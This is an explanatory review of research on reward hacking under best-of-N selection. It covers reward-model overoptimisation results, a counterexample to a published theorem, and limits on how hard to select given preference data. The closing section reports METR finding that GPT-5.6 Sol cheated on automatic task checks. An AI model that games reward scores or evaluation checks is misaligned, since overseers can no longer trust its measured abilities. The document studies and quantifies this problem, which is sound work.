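*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains the rise and fall. A larger N makes the samples more likely to include a good answer, but also more likely to include a bad answer with an inflated score. If ε is the root-mean-square gap between U and V under the starting model, the loss from such errors is at most about a constant times ε√N. This bound comes from the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as the variance penalty for quantilizers. The paper also constructs tasks in which the loss grows this quickly.

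Their experiments used problems with known answers, so V is whether the answer is correct. The table shows the percentage change in the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, under best-of-8,192 relative to a single answer. GSM8K contains primary-school arithmetic problems, the MMLU questions cover maths and chemistry, and MATH contains harder maths problems.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
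|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 for GSM8K, 6 for MMLU and 4 for MATH, so imitation is clearly better in only one of the twelve cases, the weakest reward model on GSM8K. In that case, accuracy rose at first, then fell as N grew. With the other three reward models, choosing the best of 8,192 answers still beat choosing one at random. This counts against the general claim that strong selection does worse than imitation on average.

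Huang and colleagues also tested an alternative to best-of-N, the policy with the best guarantee when a designer knows only a limit on the variance of hidden value. On GSM8K, it gained 0.9% with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N lost 5.6%, but it made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison slightly favours the new method because the table reports its best setting, while best-of-N used a fixed N.

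In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tried a different remedy, training a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. When the network predicted badly, the answer was probably unusual, so they lowered its score. They tested this with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored by OASST. Each pair of figures below gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

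| Basis for choosing an answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| How ordinary the answer is | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the answer the reward model ranked highest at N = 512 was almost always wrong. This seems to have been partly due to long answers. In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a long but wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty for unusual answers moved that answer to 996th.

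On the two harder benchmarks, the best method ignored the reward model and chose the most ordinary of N answers. This selects as hard as choosing the highest-scoring answer, only by a different measure, and can still make an answer up to N times as likely as it was, so it isn't imitation. It also seems to have beaten imitation. On BIG-Bench Hard, the most ordinary of 512 answers was correct 22% of the time. A single answer can have been correct at most about 17% of the time, because the results for each method include N = 1, when there is only one answer to choose.

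Yu and colleagues describe the combined method's improvement on GSM8K as monotonic, but in their table accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points from its peak. The penalty greatly reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

### What average accuracy leaves out

In all these experiments, the researchers measured average true reward under one fixed definition. A guarantee covers every hidden-value function that the assumptions allow, so a rise or fall in that average can neither confirm nor refute it. On a maths test, a wrong answer can do no worse than be marked wrong. This fairly tight limit on hidden loss makes strong selection look safer than it would be in a task where an answer could cause lasting harm.

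Rare responses may not appear in the experiments. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses to each problem. A response with a probability of one in a million would be missing from about 98% of these sets. If it did appear and scored highly, the benchmark would still record only whether its final answer was correct.

The starting models aren't exact human policies either. Gao and colleagues came closest by fine-tuning models on human demonstrations, but those models still only approximated human behaviour. Later experiments often used models that developers had already trained beyond imitation to follow instructions. So when accuracy falls below that of a single answer, selection has done worse than copying the model, but copying an actual person might do better or worse than either.

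### Whether true reward peaks only once

If true reward rises to one peak and then falls, a designer can test a few values of N and use the best one. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, claim to prove that true reward changes direction at most once. Under their Theorem 1, which covers best-of-N and several similar methods, it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call this result the "inevitability of reward hacking", although it allows true reward to rise throughout.

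The theorem is false as stated, because it places no condition on how true reward varies along the ranking. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong. Ranked by score, the top 0.1% of answers are right, the next 9.9% are wrong, the next 40% are right and the bottom half are wrong. This meets the theorem's conditions, but the accuracy of best-of-N changes direction twice:

| N | 1 | 3 | 45 | 1,000 |
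|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 61% | 5% | 63% |

With a few samples, best-of-N usually picks an answer from the good middle group. With 45 samples, the highest-scoring answer nearly always comes from the bad group above it, and with 1,000 there is a good chance that it comes from the very top. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-N if true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases.

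The mistake matters for choosing N. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm uses a sample of answers with known true rewards to find the value of N at which true reward stops changing. In the example, it could select N = 45, the worst choice available. Likewise, accuracy that improves up to the largest N tested may not keep improving beyond it.

Their experiments did produce the familiar pattern in which true reward rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. In one, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the score accurate except at the top of the ranking, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. They compared best-of-N with a softer method that draws N answers and picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. When only the top 5% of scores were misleading and the softer method's preference for high scores was tuned using the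 true reward, its expected reward was about 10% higher than best-of-N's from around N = 50.

The experiments also used small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and tested on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In runs where true reward peaked and then fell, the softer method could reach the peak and stay there. When selecting for a higher score always lowered true reward, the best strength of selection was zero, so imitation alone did best. A designer needs some measure of true reward to know when this is the case.

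### How much selection the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a designer should optimise given the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The designer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a given prompt makes a share p of all answers relevant. If the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is at most K, its average gain in true reward is at most

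σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

Optimising beyond K = log(1 + 2pM) cannot raise this limit, because the designer doesn't know enough about which answers are good. The largest useful K therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. For best-of-N, K grows with the logarithm of N, so the number of samples worth drawing grows roughly in proportion to M.

The limit rises slowly with more comparisons. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by about 37%, from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

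To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label the comparisons, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then took the best of N answers to each of 128 new prompts, for N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average true reward at any N. This peak grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest reward model, growth with log M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

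The results include the height of the peaks but not how far true reward fell afterwards, so they provide little evidence of how much harm selecting too hard does. Finding the best N also required knowing the true reward of the test answers, and a designer who has to guess N without it may do considerably worse than the peak.

### When a system games its own test

A gap between score and intent can also distort measurements of an AI system's abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating.

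An attempt that cheats may satisfy the automatic check without doing the task. Counting it as a success measures U, while counting it as a failure comes closer to measuring V. The benchmark experiments avoid this problem because their designers fixed the correct answers in advance, but in long, open-ended tasks someone has to notice the cheating before deciding how to score it. METR's finding does not cover a system that imitates people, so it is evidence of the gap between U and V in a strongly optimised model but does not show how much smaller the gap would be under imitation.
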